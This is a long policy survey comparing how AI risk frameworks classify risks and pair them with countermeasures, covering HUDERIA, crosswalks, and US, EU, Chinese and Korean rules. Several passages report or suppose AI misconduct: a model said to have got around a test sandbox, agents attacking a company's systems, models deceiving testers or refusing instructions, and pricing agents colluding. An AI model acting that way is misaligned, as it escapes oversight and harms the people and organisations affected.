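The Council of Europe's *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), known as HUDERIA, explains how to assess the effects of an AI system on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the EU. Its AI committee adopted HUDERIA in November 2024. The guidance is not binding and is legally separate from the Council's treaty on AI.

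HUDERIA has four elements: a context-based risk analysis, consultation with people the system may affect, a detailed assessment of risks and impacts, and a mitigation plan. The methodology mentions the allocation of public benefits as a case where poorer people may be especially exposed to harm. The table applies the four elements to an invented city that wants to use AI to detect people who no longer qualify for housing benefit.

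| Element | What the city does |
|---|---|
| Context-based risk analysis | Examines the system's purpose, data and users; finds that past decisions were often wrong for single parents; asks whether better staffing would solve the problem without AI |
| Consultation | Talks to claimants, tenants' groups and caseworkers; learns that a few weeks without payment can lead to eviction |
| Risk and impact assessment | Estimates how serious, widespread, reversible and likely wrongful decisions would be |
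| Mitigation plan | Requires a caseworker to check each case; continues payments during appeals; sets a deadline for correcting errors; reviews results every six months |

The risk analysis comes first because it may end the process. A city can decide that the system would have little effect on rights and no further work is needed, or that the system is incompatible with rights and should not go ahead.

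If the city continues, it assesses each possible harm by its scale, scope, reversibility and probability. Scale is how serious the harm is. Scope includes how many people it affects and for how long. Reversibility is how far the city can restore people to their previous situation.

Scope also depends on how the harm is distributed. Suppose the city has 10,000 claimants, including 1,000 single parents. A trial without caseworker checks wrongly flags 300 people, 120 of them single parents. The error rate is 12% for single parents and 2% for everyone else, a difference the city would miss if it looked only at the overall rate of 3%. The methodology calls the affected share of a group its "level of exposure".

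Considering whether a harm can be reversed helps the city choose a measure that better training data alone would not provide. A late payment can replace lost money but may not recover a lost home. Continuing payments during an appeal keeps a wrong decision from leading to eviction, whatever caused the error. NIST and TC260 mostly link countermeasures to a type of harm or a flaw in the technology, while HUDERIA also requires users to consider what happens to a person after the system fails.

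The choice of measures still depends heavily on the user. HUDERIA does not pair each right with a fixed list of countermeasures. Users may reorder the elements or apply only some of them, and they decide how to combine the four variables. The methodology suggests that the calculation account for severe harm to a few people as well as milder harm to many, because a simple score based on the number of people affected could hide the evictions. A city that wants to approve its system quickly could still choose a method that produces a low score.

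More detailed tools for the first element became available in 2026. The Council of Europe announced on 25 February that its Committee of Ministers had approved them (*HUDERIA Model*, 2026), although the published decision uses the more cautious phrase "took note of". The tools help users collect information about a system's context, design and deployment, identify possible risks, and choose suitable mitigation.

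### Use in national frameworks

The first edition of Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, in 2024, included the guiding principles from the G7's Hiroshima process for companies that work with advanced AI systems. It also referred developers of such systems to the process's code of conduct. This makes the code part of Japanese policy, but not binding.

The US state of Colorado went further and gave an ISO standard some legal effect. Dhiman reports that the state's original AI law recognised both ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework as a basis for an affirmative defence, which can let a company avoid liability even if the claims against it are true. A company could therefore have benefited in court from countermeasures it had chosen itself. Colorado repealed and replaced that law in 2026.

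International drafters also adapt their texts to existing frameworks. The G7 based its code on the OECD's AI principles, and the Council of Europe wants HUDERIA to be compatible with NIST's framework and with the fundamental rights assessment under the EU's AI Act. The city in the example could therefore use much of its information for both HUDERIA and the EU assessment, provided it also met the Act's own requirements.

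## How the same risk is classified in different jurisdictions

An organisation that wants to reuse its work under several frameworks, like the city in the HUDERIA example, needs to know which risk categories correspond. A table of these correspondences is called a crosswalk. It can show, for instance, that a "hallucination" in one text is a "confabulation" in another. But frameworks also use the same word for different risks, or attach different duties to the same risk, and a simple table can hide both problems.

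### How to make a crosswalk

To compare two frameworks, an analyst chooses a unit from each, which can be a named risk, a countermeasure or an article of a law. The analyst then compares the units' definitions, because titles are unreliable, and records how the units relate. Galdon Clavell and colleagues match the 70 risk subcategories in the Eticas taxonomy to 18 other frameworks this way, using the five relations of SKOS, a web standard for linking vocabularies. In the table below, the example for "related" comes from IBM's AI Risk Atlas, and the others come from Eticas.

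| Relation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | The two units are interchangeable | Leakage of personal data; IBM's "revealing personal information in output" |
| Close | They are nearly the same | Worse outcomes for protected groups; "Discrimination" in a data privacy vocabulary |
| Broader | The other unit includes more | Worse outcomes for protected groups; NIST's Harmful Bias or Homogenization |
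| Narrower | The other unit covers only a part | Leakage of personal data; the AI Act's clause on confidentiality attacks |
| Related | They are connected, but neither includes the other | Hallucination; users who rely too much on a model |

Article 15(5) of the AI Act requires companies to protect their systems against confidentiality attacks. This category is narrower than leakage, because a chatbot can reveal one customer's address to another without any attack. A company that protects its system only against confidentiality attacks would still have to deal with the rest of the leakage risk.

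Choosing a relation takes judgement, and Galdon Clavell and colleagues do not always follow their own rules. They avoid calling a harm and an activity equivalent because the two are different kinds of thing. Yet they record an exact match between leakage of personal data and "Prevent PII leakage", a control in AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents. They also record a close match between worse outcomes for protected groups and the EU's ban on social scoring, although elsewhere they describe that ban as narrower. A bank that relied on this match might think that a test for unequal loan approvals also checked its compliance with the ban.

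Matches can also go out of date. Eticas has since renamed its leakage category and extended it to confidential business information, so a control that covers only personal data can hardly match it exactly.

### IBM: from a risk to a measure

Crosswalks between risk lists are more useful when they lead to a countermeasure. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) describes IBM's list of AI risks and Risk Atlas Nexus, a set of open-source tools that connects that list to others, including NIST's, the MIT AI Risk Repository and one from OWASP, a software security organisation. The tools store the matches in a common table format, so a company can add its own risks and link them to the rest.

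Risk Atlas Nexus also links risks to two kinds of countermeasure, detectors and NIST's recommended actions. Detectors are programs that run alongside an AI system and look for problems such as social bias or malicious instructions. A company that has recorded "hallucination" as a risk can follow the link to NIST's matching category, "Confabulation", and from there to NIST's recommended actions.

This route carries over any mistakes in the original framework. If the tools use NIST's tags unchanged, a company that looks up actions against hallucination will miss the one on checking facts, because it lacks the tag for Confabulation, NIST's term for hallucination.

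The definitions of hallucination and confabulation also differ slightly. IBM's list defines a hallucination as output that is inaccurate relative to the model's training data or input, while NIST's confabulation category covers false content that a model states with confidence. If a model learned from an outdated textbook that a drug is safe and confidently repeats this to a doctor, the answer fits NIST's category but may not be a hallucination under IBM's definition, because it matches the training data. TC260's third edition covers both kinds of error, because it defines hallucination as output that contradicts reality, invents facts or departs from the given context.

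IBM's page on hallucination lists NIST's Confabulation and OWASP's Overreliance together as "related risks". Confabulation is nearly a synonym for hallucination, while overreliance is something users do. The mapping format can record such distinctions, but the page does not show them. Bagehorn and colleagues report no test of their matches' accuracy and still consider human checks essential for compliance.

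### What the Eticas crosswalk covers

The counts below come from a published table in which Galdon Clavell and colleagues show the best match for each of eight categories in each of the 18 frameworks. The last column covers edition 2.0 of China's framework, the edition they mapped.

| Eticas category | Close or exact match | Weaker match only | No match | Match in China's edition 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
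| Bias and fairness | 12 | 1 | 5 | Close |
| Privacy and confidentiality | 12 | 1 | 5 | Close |
| Transparency and explainability | 12 | 1 | 5 | None |
| Security and misuse | 11 | 2 | 5 | Close |
| Reliability | 9 | 1 | 8 | None |
| Governance | 8 | 1 | 9 | None |
| Agentic AI | 5 | 2 | 11 | None |
| Environmental impact | 4 | 0 | 14 | None |

Galdon Clavell and colleagues emphasise the weak coverage of agents. The AI Act and NIST's general framework have only weaker matches, and ISO/IEC 42001 has none. The close matches are in AIUC-1 and two other lists written specifically for agents, and in IBM's Atlas and AIR 2024, a taxonomy drawn from regulations and company policies. Galdon Clavell and colleagues attribute the weak coverage to timing, because agents came into use within about eighteen months, while laws and standards take years to negotiate. But timing cannot explain why environmental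 impact has even fewer close matches, since computers used electricity long before agents existed.

A blank in the column for China doesn't necessarily mean that TC260's framework omits the risk. The column has no match for transparency or reliability, but editions 1.0 and 3.0 of the framework both list poor explainability and false output, and edition 2.0 probably did too. Because TC260 sorts risks by origin and Eticas sorts them by what can go wrong, Galdon Clavell and colleagues matched only whole categories, and only where they saw a clear equivalent. The blank for agents is out of date, since edition 3.0 lists four risks from agents under one heading and has an appendix on managing them.

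A risk missing from the researchers' taxonomy would have no row in a table like this, so they also worked in the other direction and looked for each of NIST's twelve generative AI risks in their taxonomy. They found direct coverage for seven, partial coverage for four and none for intellectual property. They prefer stating a gap to filling it with a weak match.

The results are still one company's interpretation. Eticas sells audits, its own auditors made the matches by hand, and it has published only 32 of its 70 subcategories. A whole category also counts as covered if only one subcategory matches.

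### When the words agree but the risks do not

"Systemic risk" is an especially confusing term because its meaning varies across the frameworks. The EU uses it only for risks from the most capable models, the International AI Safety Report uses it for effects such as job losses, and India's guidelines use it for supply-chain disruption. A crosswalk that matched these categories by name would group unrelated risks, such as a model helping someone build a weapon and a chip shortage.

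The word "nuclear" is similarly ambiguous. South Korea's high-impact areas include nuclear power, which covers AI used in the nuclear industry, such as a system that monitors a reactor's cooling pumps. The nuclear part of CBRN covers people who use AI to obtain a weapon, such as a terrorist who gets a chatbot to explain uranium enrichment.

NIST's Value Chain and Component Integration category and the supply-chain risk on China's list have similar names but cover different problems. NIST's covers third-party data, models and software that nobody has vetted, while China's covers chips, software and services that a foreign government stops a company from buying. Vetting suppliers helps with the first problem but can make the second worse if it leaves a company with a single approved supplier.

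Some mismatches come from the kind of document, so better definitions would not remove them. Dhiman identifies three such differences between ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's general framework and the AI Act:

- **Legal force.** Only the Act is binding, and only the ISO standard allows certification.
- **Who or what is governed.** The Act applies to AI systems and to companies in particular roles, such as provider or deployer. NIST's framework applies to the process of managing risk, and the ISO standard to the organisation's management system.
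- **What counts as a risk.** The Act relies largely on a list of uses, NIST's framework on measurement in context, and the ISO standard on the organisation's own criteria.

Suppose a bank has one data policy for all twelve of its AI models. An ISO auditor may accept the policy as a control for the whole organisation. For the credit model, Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires evidence about that model's own data, which the policy does not provide. A crosswalk would probably still show a match, because both texts cover "data governance". Dhiman therefore describes the mapping as many-to-many, meaning that one control can partly meet several requirements and one requirement can need several controls.

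Dhiman's table matches the Act's duty of human oversight with NIST's Human-AI Configuration. The match is doubtful because the duty is something a company does, while NIST's category includes people trusting a system too much. A bank could meet the duty on paper by assigning an employee to approve every automated decision, but the risk would remain if that employee always agreed with the system.

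### One credit-scoring system, three verdicts

One of Dhiman's worked examples is an AI system that scores credit applicants. Its status under the Act is fixed because Annex III lists credit scoring, but Dhiman leaves the results under the other two frameworks open. To fill them in, suppose a bank tests the system and finds that it wrongly rejects 3.0% of creditworthy women and 2.6% of creditworthy men, and that the bank has decided to accept a difference of up to one percentage point.

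| Framework | What decides the verdict | Verdict | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Whether the use is on the list | High-risk | A different purpose, or a change in the law |
| NIST's framework | Measured risk, compared with the bank's tolerance | Low remaining risk | New test results, or a different tolerance |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The bank's own criteria and an assessment of the impact on people | Moderate, because a refusal can stop someone from buying a home | New criteria, or the next review |

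The three verdicts are compatible because each concerns a different question. Dhiman advises organisations to record all of them and never to average them or let a good test result override the legal category. The bank in this example will have to follow Articles 9 to 15 once they apply in December 2027, however small the difference between men and women. An ISO certificate would not show that it had complied.

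The classifications can also differ in the opposite direction. Annex III does not list car insurance pricing, so an insurer's system that charged careful drivers in poor districts far too much would not be high-risk under the Act, although a measurement under NIST's framework could show a serious risk.

Recording three verdicts takes more work than recording one, but they can share most of the evidence. The bank could use its test for unequal rejections in all three assessments, with a different explanation each time. Dhiman expects this to reduce duplicated work but has not tested it in a real organisation, so the size of the saving is unknown.

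### Six risks in five places

The table below gives each risk's category and the kind of pairing it has with countermeasures. The Chinese entries refer to edition 3.0 unless another edition is named. The American column combines NIST's generative AI profile with the state laws on frontier models, and the European column combines the AI Act with the code of practice.

| Risk | China | United States | European Union | South Korea | International AI Safety Report 2026 |
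|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Secondary risk; group | Catastrophic risk in state law, group; no NIST category | Systemic risk; group | Not named; general duties for very large models | Malfunction; direct |
| CBRN misuse | Application risk; direct (edition 1.0) | NIST category and catastrophic risk; group | Systemic risk; group | Not named; general duties for very large models | Malicious use, biological and chemical only; direct |
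| False or illegal content | Inherent risk if the model invents it; group | Several NIST categories; direct and group | Transparency tier, group; bans on two kinds of sexual material, direct | Generative AI; group | Malicious use or malfunction; direct |
| Bias | Inherent risk; group | NIST category; direct and group | Part of the high-risk tier; direct (Article 10) | Not named; group duties for high-impact uses | Not covered in this edition |
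| Supply-chain cut-off | Inherent risk; group | None | None | None | None |
| Job loss | Secondary risk (edition 2.0); group at most | No NIST category | None | None | Systemic risk; direct |

The four sources that name loss of control each put it in a different class, which affects where a reader looks for countermeasures. The International AI Safety Report classes it as a malfunction, so its measures concern the model itself, such as examining its internal workings. TC260's framework groups escape from human control with effects on social structure, the environment, culture and ethics. It puts the early signs, such as a model that deceives its testers or refuses a user's instructions, under model safety, which is part of the inherent risks. A Chinese developer therefore needs to consult both chapters.

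Chinese texts also describe loss of control in two different ways. According to Outlook India, edition 1.0 of the framework describes a power-seeking AI that might also develop self-awareness, and edition 2.0 added a sudden leap in intelligence. The May 2026 policy on agents uses the term "operational loss of control", which could include an agent that deletes the wrong customer files without seeking power. That case best matches Singapore's category of erroneous or unauthorised actions, while the scenario in editions 1.0 and 2.0 is closer to the one in the International AI Safety Report.

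China and the American states classify CBRN misuse much more similarly. China Daily (2025) quotes edition 2.0 as warning that extremists or terrorists could use AI to design, make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. California's law covers a model that gives expert-level help in creating or releasing such weapons. However, the Chinese text also includes missiles, while California's law includes radiological weapons and sets a minimum scale of harm. The Chinese text also counts harm to existing arms control systems as part of the risk.

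Bias appears in most of the columns, but the reasons for addressing it differ. TC260 treats it as a technical flaw caused by a developer's choice of features and weights or by poor data, while the EU is concerned with the person who suffers discrimination. The measures overlap in practice because both approaches lead developers to examine their training data.

### Content and supply as risks in China

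In China, content can be a risk even if it is true. Al-Maamari reports that the country's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require output to follow the "Core Socialist Values" and avoid disrupting the economic or social order. An accurate article about a bank in trouble could arguably break that rule if it led customers to withdraw their money. NIST's Information Integrity category concerns false or misleading content, so the article would pass fact-checking, one of the category's measures. A Chinese provider would also need to filter for political and social effects.

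According to an OhmyNews columnist, edition 3.0 includes several risks that American documents do not: illegal information that threatens ideological security, "cognitive warfare", information cocoons (closed circles of content that users and algorithms create together), the loss of cultural diversity, an intelligence gap and limits from carbon neutrality.

The contrast is smaller than the column suggests. Its American side covers mainly congressional proposals on frontier models, such as audits and kill switches. NIST's profile includes deliberate disinformation, overly uniform output and the energy use of AI, which are at least related to three of the six items. Japan's guidelines list filter bubbles, another name for information cocoons. Ideological security is the clearest case of a category without an equivalent elsewhere. A comparison of countries can therefore depend heavily on which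 document is chosen for each one.

Jurisdictions differ more clearly in how they treat export controls. Global Times, a state newspaper, reported that Wang Lihong of the Cyberspace Administration of China named five security challenges at a press conference on 1 September. Four were technical flaws, control of advanced models, threats from agents, and misuse. The fifth was "technological hegemony", in which Wang included export controls, misleading test reports that discredit other countries' models, and the use of training data to spread a country's own values.

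Whether a country lists supply disruption as an AI risk most likely depends on its position in the supply chain. China relies on chips and software that other governments can withhold, so a cut-off directly threatens its developers. An American agency has little reason to list its own government's export policy as an AI risk. India also relies on foreign suppliers and lists supply disruption, but does not blame particular countries.

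The mention of test reports could make cooperation harder. If a foreign institute finds that a Chinese model is easy to misuse, Chinese officials can treat the finding as evidence of one risk, weak safeguards, or as an example of another, technological hegemony. For example, researchers said in August that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had got around a sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Standard.

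### Rights in Europe, capability in the American states

The AI Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights, and most of the uses it lists are situations in which a decision can harm someone's rights. It therefore treats even a technical-sounding risk such as poor explainability as a matter of rights. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation from the deployer. Galdon Clavell and colleagues point out that this explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the main reasons for the result. TC260, by contrast, lists poor explainability as an inherent risk of algorithms, because nobody can easily predict an opaque system's output, correct its faults or trace who was responsible.

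The countermeasures differ accordingly. An engineer could make a credit model much easier to debug without helping a rejected applicant, who would not understand a chart of the model's internal features. Conversely, the bank could send the applicant a clear letter about income and unpaid debts while its engineers still struggled to find a fault in the model. The two entries are related, but a crosswalk that marked them as an exact match would be wrong.

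The Act's list of high-risk uses also explains some of the gaps in the European column. Job loss results from many companies' decisions and does not correspond to any single use or applicant's right. The code of practice starts from what models can do, so it covers loss of control and CBRN misuse, which are not on the Act's list.

The laws of California, New York and Illinois also start from powerful models, but they cover only catastrophic harm. Their definitions therefore leave out bias, one of the best-covered subjects in NIST's profile. OhmyNews summarises the United States as classifying AI by how powerful a model is, South Korea by where AI is used, and China by what AI does. This summary fits the American state laws and South Korea's high-impact uses. It does not fit NIST, which sorts mainly by harm, or South Korea's threshold for very large models, which depends on computing power.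 Its description of China fits the new chapters on agents better than the Chinese framework as a whole, which still sorts risks by origin.

### Do China and the United States agree on the risks?

Brian Tse of Concordia AI told Reuters that "Chinese and American experts largely agree on AI risks" but frame and prioritise them differently. China's framework and California's law support his claim of agreement on the most severe risks, as both include weapons, AI-enabled cyberattacks and loss of control. Wang's September warning about models that bypass sandboxes and attack real systems could also have appeared in an American company's safety report.

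Even the difference in framing has narrowed. The Standard describes the American debate as focused on threats to humanity's existence, while Chinese policymakers have generally considered AI powerful but governable. Edition 3.0 of TC260's framework now calls for timely action against risks to human survival and for common guidelines on catastrophic risks. Its preface also warns that self-improving AI may develop faster than people can foresee or control.

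An OhmyNews columnist argues, by contrast, that Americans see the danger as technology that escapes human control, while the Chinese government sees it as technology that escapes the order of state and society. On this reading, the Chinese government also counts American technology controls among the dangers, and although both governments use the word "safeguard" in negotiations, they want to guard against different things.

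Tse was speaking about experts, while the OhmyNews columnist compares official priorities, so their views conflict less than they seem to. An engineer in Beijing and one in San Francisco can agree on how an agent escapes a sandbox even if their governments disagree about illegal speech. But official priorities determine which risks receive binding rules, and in China content control came first. The columnist's argument is therefore a better guide to past regulation, though Tse's may be more useful for identifying what experts on both sides could work on together.

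China and the United States could both list AI-enabled cyberattacks as a risk, with nearly the same definition, and each could regard the other country's models as the main source. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. American officials also worry about AI-enabled cyberattacks, which are the main focus of the June 2026 executive order.

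Anthropic has called for independent monitors inside AI companies. China has not proposed these, and relies on duties for developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. The two also disagree about open-weight models. Chinese developers promote them partly because security teams can inspect and adapt them for defence. The model repository Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2, to investigate the attack on its systems by OpenAI's agents in July, after more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful. The same openness also helps attackers remove a model's safeguards.

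A shared incident reporting system between China and the United States would show where their definitions match. If the two governments agreed to report every escape from a test environment, both would probably report similar cases. If they agreed to report "harmful content", Chinese officials could include a truthful article that caused unrest, and American officials would have no category for it.

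## Risks that have no countermeasure or only a general one

A crosswalk shows where frameworks overlap, but finding the risks that most frameworks leave without a countermeasure requires reading many documents together. Three studies have tried this. One collected countermeasures, one counted how often documents mention each risk, and one scored how firmly each document deals with each risk. All three found relatively little on the economic and social effects of AI. Their results on other risks, including loss of control, are harder to reconcile.

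### What the 831 countermeasures cover

Saeri and colleagues chose 13 well-known documents for their collection and did not search systematically for others. They had planned to rely heavily on AI assistants to extract the measures, but Saeri and colleagues found that the assistants missed some, merged others and occasionally invented new ones. People therefore checked every entry against the documents. The researchers sorted the measures into four categories with 23 subcategories:

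| Category | Measures | Share | Largest subcategory | Smallest subcategory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance and oversight | 248 | 30% | Risk management (125) | Protections against conflicts of interest (8) |
| Technical and security | 101 | 12% | Model safety engineering (38) | Model alignment (9) |
| Operational processes | 295 | 36% | Testing and auditing (127) | Staged deployment (8) |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 | 21% | Risk disclosure (44) | Outside access to systems; user rights (19 each) |
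| Not classified | 16 | 2% | | |

The Unified Control Framework is one of the seven documents that explicitly link measures to risks. It matches the risk that AI pursues goals that conflict with human ones to a system for validating a model's alignment.

Only 12% of the measures are classified as technical. Most of the others are procedures, which can reveal a problem that someone then has to fix.

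Two subcategories of measures come closest to addressing the wider effects of AI. Environmental impact management has 11 measures from five documents, including ways to use less energy. Societal impact assessment has 28 measures from seven documents, such as expert consultations and assessments of fundamental rights. A company can learn from an assessment that its product will eliminate jobs or concentrate power, but reducing the harm requires another measure.

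The 13 documents mainly address organisations that develop or deploy the most advanced systems. A retraining programme run by a labour ministry would probably not appear in them, so the study cannot show that nobody has proposed one.

### Which risks governments mention

The second, much larger study is *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025), which piloted a way to classify over 950 documents by the risks they cover. The documents come from AGORA, CSET's archive of AI laws, regulations and standards, and the list of 24 risks comes from MIT. An April 2026 update, announced in CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), extended the work to more than 1,000 documents.

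According to CSET, the researchers compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify the rest. Those six documents are less than 1% of the collection, and CSET's announcement gives no figure for how often the model agreed with the reviewers. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the project, says that a systematic validation is under way and that it uses spot checks in the meantime. A podcast summary of the April update, learnbydoingwithsteven's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, reports that the researchers also replaced a five-point scale with a more reliable three-point one.

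The model's known errors tend to overstate coverage. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that this happens when a text contains general language about governance. On an earlier page, the *AI Governance Map*, it warned that the results for "governance failure" were too unreliable to rank that risk among the most covered. The low counts are therefore probably more trustworthy than the high ones.

Both the pilot and the current map have the same three risks at the bottom:

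- **AI welfare and rights:** the treatment of AI systems that might be sentient.
- **Multi-agent risks:** harm from interactions between AI agents, such as collusion or failures that spread from one to the next.
- **Devaluation of human effort:** AI that imitates human creative or skilled work and so undermines the industries and cultures that depend on it.

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed counts. It uses the same classifications but covers only 684 US federal documents, enacted or proposed, whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. The table shows ten of the 24 risks.

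| Risk | Documents that mention it | Of these, documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0 |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1 (11%) |
| Devaluation of human effort | 16 | 0 |
| Concentration of power and unfair distribution of benefits | 21 | 1 (5%) |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 (19%) |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 (5%) |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 38 | 10 (26%) |
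| Exposure to toxic content | 38 | 17 (45%) |
| Competitive pressure to release unsafe systems | 251 | 41 (16%) |
| Security flaws in AI systems and attacks on them | 332 | 73 (22%) |

Three of these risks each appear in 38 documents, but the number of documents with detailed measures ranges from two for environmental harm to 17 for toxic content. Competitive pressure is mentioned often but also has few detailed measures. Across all 24 risks, documents mention a risk 2,628 times and give detailed measures in 796 of those cases, or 30%.

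### Coverage is not the same as a pairing

Hung and colleagues give each document one of three scores for each risk. "No coverage" means that the document does not mention the risk. "Minimal coverage" means that it mentions the risk briefly without specific measures. "Good coverage" means that it describes comprehensive measures with clear procedures, typically in at least a paragraph.

A document with minimal coverage of a risk therefore names the risk without pairing it with a countermeasure. The invented clinic framework described at the beginning treats emotional dependence this way. A reader who knew only that the framework "covers" emotional dependence might assume the clinics had a plan for it.

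The scale can also miss pairings. The clinic's rule to delete names from stored conversations is a direct pairing, but it is too specific to count as minimal coverage and, at one sentence, too short to count as good coverage. A measure can also help against a risk the document never names. NIST's generative AI profile has protocols for deactivating a system but no category for loss of control, so a coder who looked only for that risk could miss the protocols.

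Document counts are an imperfect measure because they give a failed bill the same weight as a major executive order and include many texts that have no effect today. According to learnbydoingwithsteven, 44% of the binding documents in the full collection are in force and 43% are defunct.

AGORA leaves out most general laws, although many of them apply to AI. This matters for Hung and colleagues' comparison of AGORA with a survey of 272 experts, who rated how vulnerable each of 14 sectors is to each risk on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers converted each rating to a scale from 0 to 1, then subtracted the share of documents on that risk that also mention the sector. For example, a rating of 5 for finance's vulnerability to fraud becomes 1. If 20% of the documents that mention fraud also mention finance, the difference is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

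Finance had the largest overall gap of any sector on this measure. But a bank that uses AI still has to follow banking, consumer and fraud law, almost none of which is in the data. The formula also produces a gap nearly everywhere, because the experts rated most sectors as fairly vulnerable and hardly any sector appears in every document about a risk. Hung and colleagues therefore present the results as a ranking of where to look more closely, not as a measure of missing protection.

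### Twenty-one instruments and one scorer

Franklin (2026), in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, compared 21 instruments with 29 risk subcategories in eight domains. The instruments include laws, voluntary frameworks, company policies and international declarations. Each combination received a score:

- 0 if the instrument does not mention the risk
- 1 if it mentions the risk in a preamble or a principle, without operative provisions
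- 2 if it has specific requirements, guidelines or recommended practices
- 3 if audits, penalties, licensing or an oversight body back those provisions

This comes closer to counting pairings than the other two studies, since a 2 or a 3 requires a provision that addresses the risk. The average of all 609 scores was 0.64. Of the 168 combinations at the level of whole domains, 58% scored 0, 30% scored 1, 10% scored 2 and 2% scored 3. Almost all the 3s went to the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

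The table compares the average score in five of the domains with those of two companies' rules for their own models, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

| Risk domain | Average of 21 instruments | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 1.04 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Governance and institutions | 0.85 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Security and conflict | 0.73 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
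| Human and societal | 0.35 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Economic and systemic | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

The AI Act scored 1.3 on alignment and control and 0.5 on security and conflict, well below both companies' scores. Franklin warns that detailed company rules on technical safety can make AI governance look more complete than it is, because those rules hardly cover labour or the companies' own market power.

Franklin did all the scoring alone, so there is no measure of how often two scorers would disagree. They could easily differ on whether something is a principle or a recommended practice. If another scorer gave one point more in one of every ten combinations, the average would rise from 0.64 to 0.74. That would not change the broad picture, but it might change the order of domains with similar scores. Franklin has published the scores with the excerpts and reasoning behind them, so others can check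 them.

The published results are also inconsistent. Franklin reports that no company policy scored 3 on any subcategory, but an average of 2.3 requires at least one score of 3. Either some company policies did score 3, or the domain scores are not simple averages.

Averages across instruments are hard to interpret. If one law dealt with a risk fully (a score of 3) and the other 20 instruments ignored it (0), the average would be 3 ÷ 21, or 0.14. If all 21 only mentioned the risk (1 each), the average would be 1. People would usually be safer in the first case, at least where the law applied.

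Some of the 29 subcategories are countermeasures rather than risks. Two of these, "crisis coordination mechanisms" and "macroprudential AI regulation" (rules to protect the economy as a whole), scored close to zero. An instrument could address a risk seriously through a different remedy and still receive a 0.

How well loss of control appears to be covered depends on which documents a study samples and how it categorizes measures. Alignment and control is the best-covered domain in Franklin's study, but Saeri and colleagues found only nine alignment measures, and Hung and colleagues found just 38 federal documents that mention AI pursuing its own goals. Franklin chose instruments partly for their relevance to frontier AI, so the topic was bound to appear in them more often than in federal documents, which cover subjects ranging from weather research to staff training. Franklin also links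 the domain's high score to tools such as safety evaluations, which Saeri and colleagues would mostly count as testing rather than alignment.

### Why gaps arise

All three teams offer explanations for the pattern, but none has tested them. The MIT AI Risk Initiative suggests that coverage depends on how mature a topic is and how easily it fits existing legal concepts. Franklin argues that issuers write about the risks their existing tools can handle, regardless of how large those risks are. Hung and colleagues observe that coverage tends to be thin where harm is indirect or builds up slowly, or where nobody is clearly responsible. There seem to be at least four different causes, and each would need a different response.

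Some risks, such as the devaluation of human effort, have no known technical countermeasure. Suppose a magazine stops commissioning illustrators because an image generator is cheaper. Each generated picture may be lawful, accurate and inoffensive, so filters and red teams would find nothing wrong with it. A label would inform readers, but the editor who made the decision already knows the pictures are generated. The remaining options are policies, such as copyright rules or subsidies for artists. None of the 16 federal documents that mention this risk describes detailed measures against it.

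A countermeasure may exist but be outside the powers of the body that issued the framework. If an AI system caused an emergency in several countries at once, their governments would need an agreed procedure for sharing information and deciding who acts. Aviation, nuclear energy and finance have international bodies for this purpose. A national standards committee can tell domestic companies whom to contact, but it cannot require a foreign government to respond. Job losses present the same problem within one country, because the response involves labour ministries, schools and social insurance. In such cases, a framework can at least name the body that would have to act.

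Other risks are too new for a framework's text to cover. For example, if two hotel chains each let an AI agent set room prices, the agents might learn to keep prices high together, even though neither chain asked for this. Testing either agent alone would not reveal the problem. A framework written for chatbots would have had little reason to include this case. Franklin estimates that the AI Act took about three years from proposal to enforcement, while the step from GPT-4 to widely used agents took about two.

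Hung and colleagues add that some federal proposals took more than a year to become law. Their longest example, at 664 days, is weak evidence because it is a flood observation law that mentions AI only as a possible research priority. Voluntary texts can appear sooner. Singapore launched its framework for agents in January 2026, although Franklin wrote that April that no existing instrument dealt coherently with them.

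Political disagreement can also leave a risk without a countermeasure. Only one of the 21 federal documents that mention concentration of power and unfair distribution of benefits gives detailed measures against them. A legislature could tax large AI companies, break them up or require them to share computing power, but it would first have to agree on what counts as unfair. Companies have a conflict of interest, and Franklin does not expect any of them to write binding rules about its own market concentration. More research would help less here than with multi-agent risks, because the dispute is largely about what people want.

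AI welfare combines several of these causes. Researchers disagree about whether an AI system could be harmed at all and about how anyone would find out, so a measure adopted today could easily protect nothing. Given this disagreement, it is not surprising that there are no federal documents on the subject.

### Does every risk need its own measure?

A framework with 26 risks does not need 26 separate countermeasures, because one safeguard often addresses many risks. A hospital that records every action of its AI agent can use the same log to trace a leaked patient file, an unauthorised order and a wrong dose. Three separate logs would cost more and might be inconsistent.

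The work on the MIT collection gives this view some support. Saeri and colleagues tried grouping the measures by the risk they address, but they could fit more of them into a structure based on the life cycle of a system and on whether a measure targets technology or people. Some of the conditions they found, such as a good safety culture, are hard to describe as separate actions and harder still to assign to one risk.

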